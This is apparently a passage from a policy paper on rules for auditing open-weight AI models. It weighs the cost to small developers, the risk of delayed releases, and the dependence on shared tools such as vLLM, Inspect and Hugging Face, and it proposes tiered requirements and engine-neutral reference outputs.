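Small developers may not be able to afford new obligations, and staff time is a more serious problem than computing. Someone has to build the container, answer questions and update the tests when the template changes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* raises a similar concern even about leading companies, which may lack people with the right experience. The computing cost is modest. Moonshot's six checks for hosts took 15 hours on two servers, which would cost about $1,600 at Spheron's November price for B300s, and a model that fits on one GPU would cost far less to check.

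A rule could reduce this burden by requiring less of developers whose models are small or conventional. These developers could publish only the template tests and settings file and rely on an engine's existing support, while developers of models near the frontier would supply the full package. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers for deciding how openly to release a model based on its risks, and the same risk assessment could also determine how much help auditors receive.

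The second objection is that requirements would slow releases. K3's 11-day gap suggests that a short delay is workable for a developer that cooperates with the engine teams. But a smaller company might lose customers to a rival that published first, and a developer could avoid the rules by keeping its model closed. Auditors would then be worse off, with a model they may not be allowed to examine instead of one that is hard to run. National rules also have limited reach, because a company elsewhere can publish a similar model with minimal evaluation.

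Requiring documentation without delaying the release would avoid much of this problem. For example, a developer could publish the settings and template tests with the weights, then add reference outputs for more types of processor within two weeks. The earliest audits would still be less reliable, but auditors could check and correct them once the additional outputs were published.

The objection about dependence on a few platforms is harder to answer. If the official container uses vLLM and every auditor runs it, a vLLM error can affect the developer's reference and all the audits in the same way, so the results would agree but be wrong. Inspect creates a similar risk for scoring, since AISI, METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI all use it. Hugging Face distributes most of the models discussed here, maintains the Transformers library and hosts Batzner and colleagues' database of results, so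 a mistake or policy change there could disrupt several steps at once.

Rules can limit dependence on any one inference engine by specifying the outputs a model should produce and leaving the choice of software open. An auditor can check a token sequence or a table of probabilities with vLLM, SGLang or code written from scratch. For the most important models, the developer could produce these reference outputs with two independent implementations and explain any differences. That would roughly double the work of supporting a new architecture, so it would be hard to justify for the thousands of minor models on Hugging Face.
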